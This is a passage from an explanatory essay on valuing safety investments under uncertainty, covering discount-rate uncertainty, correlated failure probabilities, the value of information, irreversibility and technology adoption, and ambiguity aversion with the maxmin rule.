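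Pandey and van der Weide (2017), in *Stochastic renewal process models for estimation of damage cost over the life-cycle*, report that studies of damage from earthquakes, storms and floods typically calculate the expected cost using either a homogeneous Poisson process or a renewal process over an infinite horizon. In a homogeneous Poisson process, events arrive at a constant average rate, regardless of when the last one occurred. In a renewal process, the waiting times between events all follow the same distribution. The expected number of events in a Poisson process is the rate multiplied by the time, so a spread in the rate around the same mean does not change the expected number.

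A spread in the average interval between events does change the expected cost. Engineers often express a hazard as an interval, such as a flood "every 20 years". The expected number of floods in 30 years is 30 divided by the average interval in years, which is a convex function of the interval. An interval known to be 20 years gives 1.5 floods. If the interval is equally likely to be 10 or 30 years, the expected number is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2. At 100 million a flood, the expected loss rises from 150 to 200 million, so a safeguard that removes the hazard for 175 million becomes worth buying. Intervals of 10 and 30 years correspond to annual rates of 10% and 3.3%, so the mean rate is 6.7% instead of 5%. Before widening an estimate, the analyst therefore has to decide whether to hold the mean interval or the mean rate fixed, which depends on which one the expert estimated.

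### Uncertain discount rates

Present value is also a convex function of the discount rate. Suppose a company will lose 100 million in 50 years unless it pays 20 million today for a safeguard. At a discount rate of 4%, the loss has a present value of 14.1 million, so the company should not buy the safeguard. At 1% the present value is 60.8 million, and at 7% it is 3.4 million. If those two rates are equally likely, the mean rate is still 4%, but the mean present value is 32.1 million, so the company should buy the safeguard.

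In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argues that analysts should average discount factors rather than discount rates. A discount factor is the value today of one dollar at a later date. The effective discount rate is the constant rate that would give the same present value as the average factor, and it falls as the date moves further away.

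| Years until the loss | Present value of 100 million at 4% | Average present value at 1% and 7% | Effective rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 67.6 million | 70.7 million | 3.5% |
| 50 | 14.1 million | 32.1 million | 2.3% |
| 100 | 2.0 million | 18.5 million | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.04 million | 6.8 million | 1.4% |

Weitzman proves that the effective rate eventually approaches the lowest rate the analyst considers possible. At any date, it is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability multiplied by its discount factor. The discount factor shrinks much faster at 7% than at 1%, so the higher rate soon has almost no weight. After 50 years, the 1% case supplies 95% of the average present value.

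Christian Gollier, another economist, found the opposite result by valuing the costs at the end of the period. The company could invest the 20 million for 50 years instead of buying the safeguard. The investment would grow to 32.9 million at 1% and 589 million at 7%, an average of 311 million. That is more than the loss of 100 million, so by this calculation the company should decline the safeguard. The most it should pay is 6.4 million, which corresponds to an effective rate of 5.6%. Over longer periods, the effective rate rises towards the highest possible rate. Jensen's inequality applies to both calculations because growth and discounting are both convex functions of the rate, so a spread in the rate raises both the average future value of the investment and the average present value of the loss.

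Gollier and Weitzman addressed the conflict together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They conclude that neither original formula is likely to be right as it stands, because an extra dollar isn't equally useful in every scenario. If capital earns 7% for 50 years, people end up much richer than if it earns 1%, and an extra million does them less good. Each scenario should therefore be weighted by how useful an extra dollar would be in it, which economists call marginal utility. When people plan their saving and consumption optimally, the two methods then give the same effective rate, which declines over time towards the lowest possible rate.

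If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. An extra million in year 50 is then about 18 times as useful in the 1% world as in the 7% world. Weighting the two outcomes by this usefulness lowers the average value of the company's investment from 311 million to 62 million. That is less than the 100 million loss the safeguard would prevent, so the company buys the safeguard. Gollier and Weitzman show that Weitzman's original formula is exactly right with this utility function.

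Freeman (2010) also agrees with Weitzman. He proves that maximizing expected future value can lead a risk-neutral planner to reject projects that raise expected utility, because the planner wants to smooth consumption over time. The two arguments make a good case for a declining discount rate, but both depend on how much people value money at different times or in different futures. Averages of money alone can't show which method is right, since they support either one.

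The effect is large only if uncertainty about the rate persists. Weitzman assumes that it never fully resolves, and says the result still holds approximately if rates return to normal only very slowly. If a coin toss instead set the rate at 1% or 7% each year, the loss in 50 years would have a present value of about 14.7 million, only slightly more than at a constant 4%.

His argument also requires the project's payoff to be uncorrelated with the state of the world. This may not hold for a safeguard, because a richer society has more to lose. If the loss is 50 million in the 1% world and 150 million in the 7% world, its mean is still 100 million, but its present value falls from 32.1 to 17.7 million. The company should then decline the safeguard at 20 million.

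For most safety investments, the period is too short for uncertainty about the discount rate to matter much. Pannell Discussions' *328. Weitzman discounting* (2019) recommends the method for benefit-cost analyses that cover 100 years or more, and recommends also accounting for uncertainty in the other key variables. The effect is also smaller when the range of plausible rates is narrower. If the rates are 3% and 5% instead of 1% and 7%, the loss in 50 years has a present value of 15.8 million, and the company declines the investment, as it would at 4%.

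### Barriers that share an unknown failure probability

Many plants have two barriers, such as a pair of relief valves, and an incident happens only if both fail. If each valve has a 5% chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.05², or 0.25%.

Suppose the valves come from the same production run and the buyer doesn't know how good it was. Each valve in the run has a failure probability of 0.1% or each has one of 9.9%, with equal chances. The mean is still 5%, but the probability that both fail is the average of 0.0001% and 0.98%, which is 0.49%. For any shared unknown probability *p*,

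P(both fail) = *E*[*p*²] = (*E*[*p*])² + Var(*p*)

The variance, Var(*p*), is the square of the standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 4.9 percentage points, and its square makes up nearly half of the total. The effect is larger with three such valves, because the probability that they all fail rises almost fourfold, from 0.0125% to 0.0485%.

Suppose an incident costs 500 million, and the buyer can add a backup system of a different design that costs 1.2 million and removes 60% of the incident probability. The backup breaks even at an incident probability of 0.4%. A buyer who knows the failure probability is 5% declines, because the backup would lose 0.45 million on average. A buyer who is unsure about the production run should accept, because the expected gain is 0.27 million.

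Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, attribute the effect to shared epistemic uncertainty, the kind that better information could reduce. This uncertainty can make random events statistically dependent, and an analyst who misclassifies it may overlook the dependence. The valves don't have to be physically connected. If the buyer knew the true quality of the production run, one valve's failure would not change the other's failure probability. But the buyer doesn't know the quality, so, as with Howard's nuclear plants, a first failure is evidence about the second valve and raises its failure probability from 5% to 9.8%.

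Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen illustrate this with two simple examples, one about systems of components and the other about reliability over time. The warehouse resembles the second, since its 30 years are like 30 components with the same unknown failure probability, and it is lost if any one of them fails. Because the components share an unknown probability, their failures tend to occur together, which makes it more likely that all of them fail but less likely that at least one does. If a plant has an incident when either of two valves fails, the same doubt lowers the incident probability from 9.75% to 9.51%.

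Clustering also makes an identical backup less valuable. If the plant has only one valve, a second one from the same run prevents an expected loss of 23.75 million when the failure probability is known to be 5%, but only 22.55 million when the quality of the run is in doubt. At a price of 23 million, that doubt means the second valve is no longer worth buying. The same uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for a backup of a different design and weakens the case for another copy of the same one.

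Whether two components share an unknown is often a matter of judgement. In an example from the NRC slides, the spread of a crack through a weld depends on local conditions such as the metal's copper content. An analyst can treat those conditions as varying randomly from weld to weld or as facts that someone could in principle discover, and according to the slides, the appropriate model depends on the question. If copper content varies independently between welds, the probability that two welds both fail is the square of the mean failure probability, even when each weld's copper content is unknown, but if all the welds came from one batch with an unknown copper content, the variance must be added to that square.

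In probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method for estimating failure risks at nuclear plants, analysts apply this correction by treating the data for two components as correlated if both failure rates come from the same distribution. Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that this gives overly conservative answers, and that assuming uncorrelated data is more realistic and still conservative. Their warning is reasonable for components that only belong to the same broad class, such as two pumps that may share a database entry even though one is well maintained and the other isn't. But for two valves with the same unknown failure probability, the correct probability of a joint failure is 0.49%, and 0.25% is too low by almost half.

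### Inputs that move together

In the valve example, the two inputs that move together are the failure probabilities of the valves. The probability of an incident and the size of its loss can also move together. The mean of their product is

*E*[*pL*] = *E*[*p*] × *E*[*L*] + Cov(*p*, *L*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *L*), is the average product of the deviations of *p* and *L* from their means. It is positive if high probabilities tend to go with large losses, negative if they tend to go with small ones, and zero if the inputs are independent.

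If the mean incident probability rises to 1.8% and an incident causes a loss of 100 million, the expected loss is 1.8 million. The safeguard that removes 60% of the incident probability prevents 1.08 million of that expected loss. This is less than its cost of 1.2 million, so the buyer declines it.

Now suppose the plant may have a design flaw that would make an incident both more likely and more damaging. The plant is equally likely to be sound, with an incident probability of 0.9% and a loss of 50 million, or flawed, with a probability of 2.7% and a loss of 150 million. The means are still 1.8% and 100 million. The expected loss is 0.45 million for the sound plant and 4.05 million for the flawed one, which averages 2.25 million. The safeguard now prevents an expected loss of 1.35 million, so the buyer should accept.

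| How probability and loss go together | Expected loss | Expected net saving from buying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High probability with large loss | 2.25 million | +0.15 million |
| Independent | 1.80 million | −0.12 million |
| High probability with small loss | 1.35 million | −0.39 million |

All three rows have the same means and the same spread in each input. The effect requires both spread and dependence, because the covariance is the correlation between the inputs multiplied by their two standard deviations. Doubling the spread of each input quadruples the covariance if the correlation stays the same, but even a wide spread has no effect if the correlation is zero.

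Effectiveness can also be one of the linked inputs. A safeguard that works worst where the hazard is greatest is worth less than its average effectiveness suggests. For example, a flood alarm might work well in small floods but lose power in large ones. Suppose the loss is again 100 million and there are two equally likely cases. In one, the incident probability is 1.2% and the safeguard removes 90% of it. In the other, the probability is 3.6% and the safeguard removes only 30%. Multiplying the loss by the mean probability of 2.4% and the mean effectiveness of 60% gives an expected benefit of 1.44 million, which is more than the safeguard's price of 1.2 million. But the safeguard prevents only 1.08 million of expected loss in either case, so the buyer should decline.

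Buyers often have no data on how the inputs are related. *Distribution-free risk analysis* collects formulas that use the inputs' ranges and means to set limits on the range and mean of their sums, products, quotients and other combinations, without assuming independence. In most cases these limits are exact or the tightest possible. In the design-flaw example, if the buyer knew only the means and ranges of *p* and *L*, the expected loss could be anywhere between 1.35 and 2.25 million. The safeguard breaks even only if the expected loss is at least 2.0 million, so the buyer also has to judge whether the circumstances that make an incident likely would make it severe.

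### Ratios of benefit to cost

Buyers who compare many safeguards often rank them by benefit per unit of cost. If the benefit *B* and the cost *C* are independent, then

*E*[*B*/*C*] = *E*[*B*] × *E*[1/*C*] ≥ *E*[*B*]/*E*[*C*]

The inequality holds because 1/*C* is convex in *C*. Spread in the cost raises the mean ratio but doesn't change the ratio of the means.

For a single purchase, averaging the ratio of benefit to cost can lead to the wrong decision. In the running example with an incident probability of 1.5%, the safeguard prevents an expected loss of 0.9 million. If its price is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.9 million, the mean price is 1.2 million and buying loses 0.3 million on average. But the ratio is 1.8 at the low price and 0.47 at the high one, with a mean of 1.14. An analyst who averaged this ratio over many simulation runs would recommend a safeguard that loses money on average.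 Dividing the mean benefit by the mean cost gives 0.75, which correctly indicates that the buyer should decline.

The mean ratio is the right one to use when a buyer spends a fixed budget on as many units as it will cover, as with the bednets whose price was unknown. For example, a company might have 12 million to spend on protecting its plants and have to commit to one of two designs. The first costs 1.2 million per plant and prevents an expected loss of 1.5 million. The second has the same mean price and prevents an expected loss of 1.4 million. If both prices are known to be 1.2 million, the company can protect ten plants with either design, and the first is better because it prevents 15 million of expected loss instead of 14 million.

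Suppose instead that the second design will cost either 0.4 million or 2.0 million per plant, with equal chances, and that the price will be the same at every plant. The budget would then protect either 30 plants or 6, an average of 18, and the expected prevented loss would be 25.2 million. The company should switch to the second design if it has at least 30 plants to protect. If the price varied independently from plant to plant, the high and low prices would largely average out, the budget would cover about ten plants, and the first design would again be better.

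The table shows the direction of the effect in each case when the spread widens and the means stay fixed.

| Case | Effect of the spread in the example | Direction for the decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-off loss, fixed but unknown annual probability | Expected loss falls from 78.5 to 49.3 million | Against buying |
| Recurring loss, constant but unknown annual probability | Expected loss stays at 150 million | None |
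| Recurring loss, unknown average interval | Expected loss rises from 150 to 200 million | Towards buying |
| Distant loss, unknown but persistent discount rate | Present value rises from 14.1 to 32.1 million | Towards buying, on Weitzman's argument |
| Two barriers with one shared unknown failure probability | Probability that both fail rises from 0.25% to 0.49% | Towards a backup of a different design, against a second copy |
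| Probability and loss rise together | Expected loss rises from 1.8 to 2.25 million | Towards buying |
| Effectiveness falls as probability rises | Prevented loss falls from 1.44 to 1.08 million | Against buying |
| Fixed budget, unknown price common to all units | Prevented loss rises from 14 to 25.2 million | Towards the design with the uncertain price |

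## When the spread makes it worth testing or waiting first

Often a buyer can find out more before deciding whether to buy a safeguard. An engineer can inspect a weld, or a company can wait for a study of similar plants. The spread of an estimate can then matter even when every cost is linear and the mean stays the same, because new information may change the decision.

### The value of perfect information

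The value of perfect information is the expected gain from learning an uncertain input exactly before deciding. Suppose the incident probability is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5.5%. The mean is 3%, above the break-even probability of 2%, so a buyer who must choose today buys the safeguard. It saves 2.1 million if the probability is 5.5% and loses 0.9 million if it is 0.5%, for an average saving of 0.6 million. A buyer who learned the probability first would decline at 0.5%, which would raise the expected saving to half of 2.1 million, or 1.05 million. The information is therefore worth the difference, 0.45 million.

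If the probability is equally likely to be 2.5% or 3.5%, the mean is still 3%, but the safeguard pays for itself at both values. The buyer would buy it either way, so learning which value is right is worth nothing. An exact test that costs 0.3 million therefore leaves the buyer 0.15 million better off with the wide pair and 0.3 million worse off with the narrow pair.

If *S*(*p*) is the net saving from buying at probability *p*, and zero is the net saving from declining, then

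Value of perfect information = *E*[max(*S*(*p*), 0)] − max(*E*[*S*(*p*)], 0)

The larger of *S*(*p*) and zero is zero up to the break-even probability and rises in a straight line after that. This function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality, spread in *p* raises its average, but only if there are plausible values on both sides of the break-even probability.

The formula also applies to the buyer who declined the safeguard at a mean of 1.5% and then heard from an adviser that the estimate should be wider.

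| Plausible values of *p* | Mean | Choice without a test | Value of perfect information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2%, 1.5%, 1.8% | 1.5% | Decline | 0 |
| 0.5%, 1.5%, 2.5% | 1.5% | Decline | 0.10 million |
| 0.2%, 0.3%, 4.0% | 1.5% | Decline | 0.40 million |
| 2.5%, 3.5% | 3.0% | Buy | 0 |
| 0.5%, 5.5% | 3.0% | Buy | 0.45 million |

If an exact test costs 0.3 million, the best decision is to decline under the narrow estimate but to test under the skewed one, although both have the same mean. The wide estimate isn't wide enough to justify the test, so declining is still best.

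The distance between the mean and the break-even probability matters as much as the spread. If the two plausible values lie one percentage point above and below the mean, perfect information is worth 0.3 million at a mean of 2%, 0.15 million at 2.5%, and nothing at 3%.

"Perfect" here means knowing the probability of an incident, but not whether one will happen. With the 0.5% and 5.5% values, knowing the probability is worth 0.45 million. Knowing whether an incident would happen without the safeguard would be worth 1.16 million, but no inspection can reveal that. In their example of three protection systems, Straub and colleagues value knowing everything, including the future load, at 2.3 million euros. They value knowing everything except the random part of the load at 0.92 million euros, and consider this the better figure to report.

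### Tests that can be wrong

Real tests, including evaluations of AI systems, are sometimes wrong. Suppose an inspection gives a result of either "high" or "low", and is equally likely to be right whether the true probability is 5.5% or 0.5%. A buyer who gets a "low" result should lower their estimate of the probability, but not all the way to 0.5%.

| Chance that the report is right | Incident probability after a "low" report | Value of the inspection |
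| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 70% | 2.0% | 0 |
| 80% | 1.5% | 0.15 million |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.30 million |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.45 million |

An inspection that is right 60% of the time provides evidence, but it isn't worth paying for because the buyer would still buy the safeguard after a "low" report. At a price of 0.3 million, the inspection is worth buying only if it is right more than 90% of the time.

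Straub and colleagues calculate what it would be worth to observe more loads before choosing a protection system. The value rises with the number of observations towards a limit of 336,000 euros, the value of knowing the load distribution's uncertain parameter exactly. A buyer can use a limit like this to reject any study that costs more, without working out how accurate the study would be.

### Choosing which input to study

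When several inputs are uncertain, the buyer can calculate the value of learning each one separately. Straub, Ehre and Papaioannou (2021), in *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity*, do this for an owner who can either leave a structure as it is or replace it with one that has a negligible chance of failing. The threshold for replacement is the break-even failure probability, and their method has four steps:

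1. Calculate the failure probability with every input uncertain, and find the better option.
2. Fix one input at a possible value and recalculate the failure probability.
3. If the new probability is on the same side of the threshold, count the value of that finding as zero. Otherwise, count the difference in expected cost between the two options.
4. Average the results over all the values that the input could take.

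In one example, replacing a component costs 1 million and its failure costs 100 million, so replacement is worthwhile if the probability of failure is above 1%. The component fails if the load on it exceeds its resistance, which has a probability of 0.74%, so the owner leaves it in place. Learning the load exactly would be worth about 454,000, and learning the resistance about 349,000. Learning the error in the model used to predict the resistance would be worth about 131,000, or 10% of the sum of the separate values for all four inputs. If replacement cost only 100,000, the threshold would be 0.1% and the owner would replace the component. The share for the model error would then fall to 0.5%, because almost nothing the owner could learn about it would change that decision.

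Analysts more often rank inputs by how much of the variance in a model's result each one explains, a measure called the Sobol' index. This can point to the wrong input. For the foundation of an offshore wind turbine, one parameter of the load distribution explains about 70% of the variance in the logarithm of the failure probability, while the rate at which the soil gets stronger with depth explains about 5%. But with a repair cost of 100,000 and a failure cost of 100 million, the load parameter accounts for about 28% of the summed information values and the soil parameter for about 34%. These estimates are too noisy to show which input is more valuable to study, but the soil clearly deserves far more attention than its index suggests. If the repair cost only 10,000, learning about the soil would be worth almost nothing.

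The comparison of three protection systems shows why. On expected cost, the best choice is the system priced at 15 million euros, with a total of 15.8 million once expected losses are included. Straub and colleagues give these values for learning each input:

| Input | Value of learning it exactly (euros) | Chance that the choice changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity of the 13 million system | 459,000 | 36% |
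| Uncertain parameter of the load distribution | 336,000 | 37% |
| Capacity of the 15 million system | 81,000 | 7% |
| Cost per unit of excess load | 2,000 | 1% |
| Capacity of the 17 million system | 0 | 0% |

The strength of the cheapest system is the most valuable input to study, even though the owner doesn't currently plan to buy that system. If it turned out to be strong enough, the owner could save up to 2.8 million. The most expensive system can't become the best choice however strong it is, because its price alone is more than 15.8 million. The cost per unit of excess load has a standard deviation of a third of its mean, but it would change the choice only if it were below about 45% of its mean or above about 2.8 times its mean.

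Straub and colleagues also studied a flood retention basin on the Bavarian Danube, using an intermediate version of a model. The basin costs 41.8 million euros and prevents an expected loss of 48.5 million at a discount rate of 2%. Of the three inputs they highlight, the ratio of indirect to direct damage is the most valuable to learn, at 215,000 euros. At a discount rate of 1%, the expected net benefit rises from about 7 to 28 million euros, and the value of learning any of the inputs falls to practically zero. The Sobol' indices stay the same, even though a study is no longer worth paying for.

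For the Swiss waste repository, every input had an information value of zero. How fast the rock is rising strongly affects the probability that erosion will expose the waste, but it does so at all three sites, and the same site stays the safest.

A buyer who minimizes expected cost can ignore any finding, so information never has negative value before subtracting the cost of obtaining it. A legal limit can change this. Straub and colleagues (2021) describe an owner whose estimated failure probability is slightly below the permitted maximum. More information might raise the estimate above the limit and force the owner to pay for repairs, so the owner may prefer not to know.

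### The cost of ignoring uncertainty

The value of perfect information measures what a buyer would gain by removing uncertainty. In their textbook *Uncertainty* (1990), Granger Morgan and Max Henrion also describe the expected value of including uncertainty. This is the expected loss from choosing as if every input equalled its point estimate rather than using the full distribution. Neither choice uses new information.

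| Decision | Value of perfect information | Value of including uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard, *p* either 0.5% or 5.5% | 0.45 million | 0 |
| Warehouse, annual fire probability either 0.1% or 9.9% | 17.8 million | 10.7 million |
| Three protection systems | 0.92 million | 2.5 million |

For the safeguard, the value of including uncertainty is zero because only the mean affects the decision when the buyer can't learn anything first. For the warehouse, the value is 10.7 million, the amount an analyst loses by using the mean annual probability. The value would also be positive for the original safeguard if the analyst used a median that fell on the opposite side of break-even from the mean.

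An owner who chooses among the three protection systems using only the mean inputs would pick the cheapest one and pay about 2.5 million euros more on average than an owner who includes the spread. Once the spread is included, perfect knowledge of everything except the random part of the load would save only another 0.92 million euros. The owner should therefore pay for a proper uncertainty analysis before paying for any measurements.

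### Waiting when a choice is irreversible

Waiting is a kind of test, but it takes time. Suppose a free study will show in a year whether the ten-year incident probability is 0.5% or 5.5%, and the risk is the same every year. The safeguard costs 1.2 million whenever the buyer installs it and has no resale value. Ignoring discounting, buying now saves 0.6 million on average.

A buyer who waits has no protection in the first year and then buys only if the probability is 5.5%. The remaining nine years of protection would then prevent an expected loss of 2.97 million, leaving 1.77 million after paying for the safeguard. This has a 50% chance of happening, so waiting saves about 0.89 million on average, and the buyer should wait. If the two possible probabilities were 2.5% and 3.5%, the study couldn't change the choice, and the only effect of waiting would be to lose 0.18 million of protection.

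Waiting is better here because the buyer can't get the money back. If the supplier would refund more than 0.84 million for the safeguard after a year, the buyer should buy it now and return it if the study shows a low probability. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck develop the general argument in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an irreversible investment holds an option much like a financial one, and gives it up by investing. The investment therefore has to be worth at least its price plus the value of that option.

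When the harm is irreversible, the same reasoning supports acting early. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a planner who expects to learn more later should count the lost chance to preserve a natural area as a cost of developing it. This holds even if the planner is risk neutral.

Suppose a company can switch to a solvent that would save it 2 million a year for ten years, but has a 10% chance of contaminating the groundwater, at a cost of 150 million. Switching now gains 5 million on average. But if a one-year study will show whether the solvent contaminates groundwater, and any contamination would start immediately and be permanent, the company should wait. It would give up the first year's saving for a 90% chance of gaining 18 million, an average of 16.2 million. If stopping after a year would leave no damage, the company should switch now, because it would also keep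 the first year's saving and gain 18.2 million on average. The safeguard in this example is the one-year pause, which is justified if the harm would be irreversible.

Many safety investments involve both money the buyer can't recover and harm that nobody can undo. Whether it is better to wait then depends partly on how much of the risk falls before the new information arrives. With the 0.5% and 5.5% values, waiting for the study is better only if less than about 27% of the ten-year risk falls in the first year.

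### Adopting a technology while learning whether it is dangerous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply this reasoning to a technology such as generative AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and some sectors using it at that point will be unable to switch back. A risk-neutral planner decides when each sector should adopt the new technology.

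In their numerical example, a sector should use the new technology when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from the new technology today, where *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the sector's output with the new and old technologies. The right side is the expected loss from being trapped, where *μ* is the current probability that the new technology is dangerous, *λ* is the annual rate at which a disaster arrives if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The bracket is a trapped sector's loss, which consists of the old technology's future output and any damage beyond the new technology's own output. The damage is *δ* times the new technology's output. The discount rate is *ρ*, and *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ are the two growth rates.

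Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, the expected time to a disaster is 20 years, half of the sectors using it can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times their output. The discount rate is 4% and the old technology grows at 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth delays adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, while a short delay gives up little compared with the large benefits still to come.

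They describe the delay as a precautionary motive that exists even though the planner is risk neutral. The possibility of permanent damage causes the delay. Doubt about whether the technology is dangerous isn't enough to explain it, because adoption depends on the product *μλ*, which starts at 1% a year, and a planner who knew that the annual risk was exactly 1% would make the same choice on the first day. After that, the uncertain planner learns from each year without a disaster, and the probability that the technology is dangerous falls from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. In this example, the chance to learn shortens the delay. With growth of 2.6%, the first sectors adopt after about 18 years under the formula, compared with about 37 years if the risk were known to stay at 1% a year.

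Uncertainty about the size of the damage has the opposite effect. Acemoglu and Lensman note that any chance of large damage makes a longer delay optimal, even if the expected damage is small. If everyone knew the damage would be small, most sectors would want to keep the new technology after a disaster, and being unable to switch back would do them little harm. A wider spread adds cases in which they would badly want to switch back but couldn't.

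The model's exact dates depend on parameters that nobody knows well, as the paper acknowledges. The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors adopt the technology, but early use might reveal dangers sooner or make them worse.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use can reveal harm but, in the model, can't be reversed. Waiting delays the benefits but keeps open the option of stopping, and may give people time to develop protections. The regulator doesn't know exactly what a firm is learning or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the firm can expand in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would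 expand the technology itself, using only its own information. A firm with private reasons to go more slowly can do so, and in the model its caution never makes society worse off on average.

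## When decision-makers care about more than the expected cost

A company may pay more for a safeguard than the expected loss it prevents because an incident would ruin the company, because it distrusts its own estimate of the probability, or because a regulator demands strong evidence of safety. Greater uncertainty about probabilities and costs affects the decision differently in each case, although people call all three caution.

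### Risk aversion and the size of the loss

A risk-averse buyer dislikes variable outcomes. If *W* is the buyer's wealth and *u* the utility of having it, the expected utilities with at most one incident and a known loss are:

Do nothing: (1 − *p*)*u*(*W*) + *p* *u*(*W* − *L*)

Buy the safeguard: [1 − (1 − *e*)*p*]*u*(*W* − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*p* *u*(*W* − *c* − *L*)

The expected utilities of investing and not investing are both linear in *p*, however curved the utility function *u* is, so uncertainty about *p* that leaves its mean unchanged still doesn't affect the choice.

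The loss *L* is inside the utility function, so its spread matters. Suppose a company has reserves of 120 million, and bankruptcy would cost it a further 80 million in lost future business. The mean incident probability is 1.5%. If an incident were certain to cost 100 million, the company would survive it. The safeguard costs 0.3 million more than it saves on average, so the company declines it.

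If the loss is equally likely to be 40 or 160 million, its mean is still 100 million, but half of all incidents bankrupt the company. The safeguard cuts the chance of bankruptcy from 0.75% to 0.30%. This reduction is worth 0.36 million, which turns the safeguard's average loss of 0.3 million into a gain of 0.06 million, so the company should buy it.

This assumes the company counts the whole 160 million. If its owners can leave creditors or victims to bear the 40 million that the reserves don't cover, the safeguard saves the owners only about 1.08 million. They would then decline it again, although the total harm is the same.

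Val and Stewart describe an owner who has set aside a fixed sum for a structure and faces serious financial trouble, possibly bankruptcy, if the life-cycle cost exceeds it. The option with the lowest expected cost may not be the best for this owner. To choose, the owner needs the whole probability distribution of the cost and a utility function.

In their example, a cheap structure has a 60% chance of failing and a more durable one has a 10% chance. A failure costs the price of the failed structure, plus demolition and other costs equal to the price of the cheap one. If the cheap structure costs 1 and the durable one costs *d* more, the expected costs are 2.2 for the cheap structure and 1.2 + 1.1*d* for the durable one. A risk-neutral owner should therefore pay up to 0.91 extra for durability. In the example, the limit is 1.25 for a risk-averse owner and 0.83 for an owner who likes risk.

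Uncertainty about the failure probability can also matter to a risk-averse owner of several structures. Suppose each of ten identical structures has a 10% chance of failing, and the owner's budget covers two repairs. Val and Stewart use the binomial distribution for the number of failures in such a group, which gives a 7% chance of three or more. If the failure probability is instead the same for all ten structures but equally likely to be zero or 20%, the expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of exceeding the budget rises to 16%.

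### Ambiguity aversion and the maxmin rule

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are well known. Daniel Ellsberg published the classic demonstration in 1961. *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory* (Baron, 2017) describes a version in which an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. A person draws one ball and can bet $100 on its colour.

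| Bet | Winning colours | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | Red | 1/3 |
| Y | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| V | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| W | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people choose X over Y, and W over V. Choosing X over Y makes sense if red is more likely than blue. Choosing W over V makes sense if "blue or yellow" is more likely than "red or yellow", which requires blue to be more likely than red. No single set of probabilities can justify both choices.

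Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule in 1989 that does. Under this rule, which economists call maxmin expected utility, the decision-maker considers a set of plausible probability distributions, finds each option's lowest expected utility across them, and picks the option with the highest minimum. The minimum chance of winning is 1/3 for X, zero for Y, 1/3 for V and 2/3 for W, so a person who follows the rule chooses X over Y and W over V.

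A risk-neutral buyer who follows the rule chooses the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost. The table applies the rule to the safeguard, which again costs 1.2 million and guards against a loss of 100 million. In the top two rows, the effectiveness is 60% and the incident probability is between 0.5% and 3%, with a mean of 1.5%. In the bottom two, the incident probability is 3% and the effectiveness is between 20% and 100%, with a mean of 60%.

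| Uncertain input | Option | Expected cost at the mean | Worst-case expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident probability | Do nothing | 1.5 million | 3.0 million |
| Incident probability | Buy | 1.8 million | 2.4 million |
| Effectiveness | Do nothing | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
| Effectiveness | Buy | 2.4 million | 3.6 million |

When the incident probability is uncertain, a buyer who minimizes expected cost declines the safeguard and a maxmin buyer accepts it. When the safeguard's effectiveness is uncertain instead, their choices reverse. If both inputs are uncertain over these ranges, the worst-case cost is 3.6 million with the safeguard and 3.0 million without it, so the maxmin buyer declines. Ambiguity aversion can therefore lead a buyer to reject a new and unproven safeguard, even when the hazard is also poorly understood.

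Only the ends of the range matter to a maxmin buyer. The buyer declines the investment if the highest plausible incident probability is 1.9% but accepts it at 2.1%, even if the true probability is almost certainly much lower. The decision at 1.9% fits Bier's point that ambiguity can make options look worse without changing which is best.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in 2005. It keeps the weights but counts high expected costs more than proportionally. Suppose a buyer squares the expected cost at each plausible value of *p* before averaging. If *p* has a 60% chance of being 0.5% and a 40% chance of being 3%, the average squared cost is 3.75 for doing nothing and 3.48 for buying, so the buyer accepts. Under the narrow estimate of 1.2%, 1.5% or 1.8%, it is 2.31 for doing nothing and 3.25 for buying, so the buyer declines. Both estimates have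 a mean of 1.5%, so the choice changes only because their spreads differ.

### Is maxmin a rational rule?

The main argument for maxmin is that the evidence often doesn't justify a single probability distribution. If an engineer can say only that *p* is between 0.5% and 3%, a buyer who assigns weights to the values in between is basing the decision on invented numbers. A maxmin buyer who accepts the safeguard knows that the expected cost is at most 2.4 million for any *p* in that range. Gilboa and Schmeidler also derived the rule from axioms, by weakening one of the axioms behind expected utility and adding one under which a decision-maker never objects to hedging between two equally good bets.

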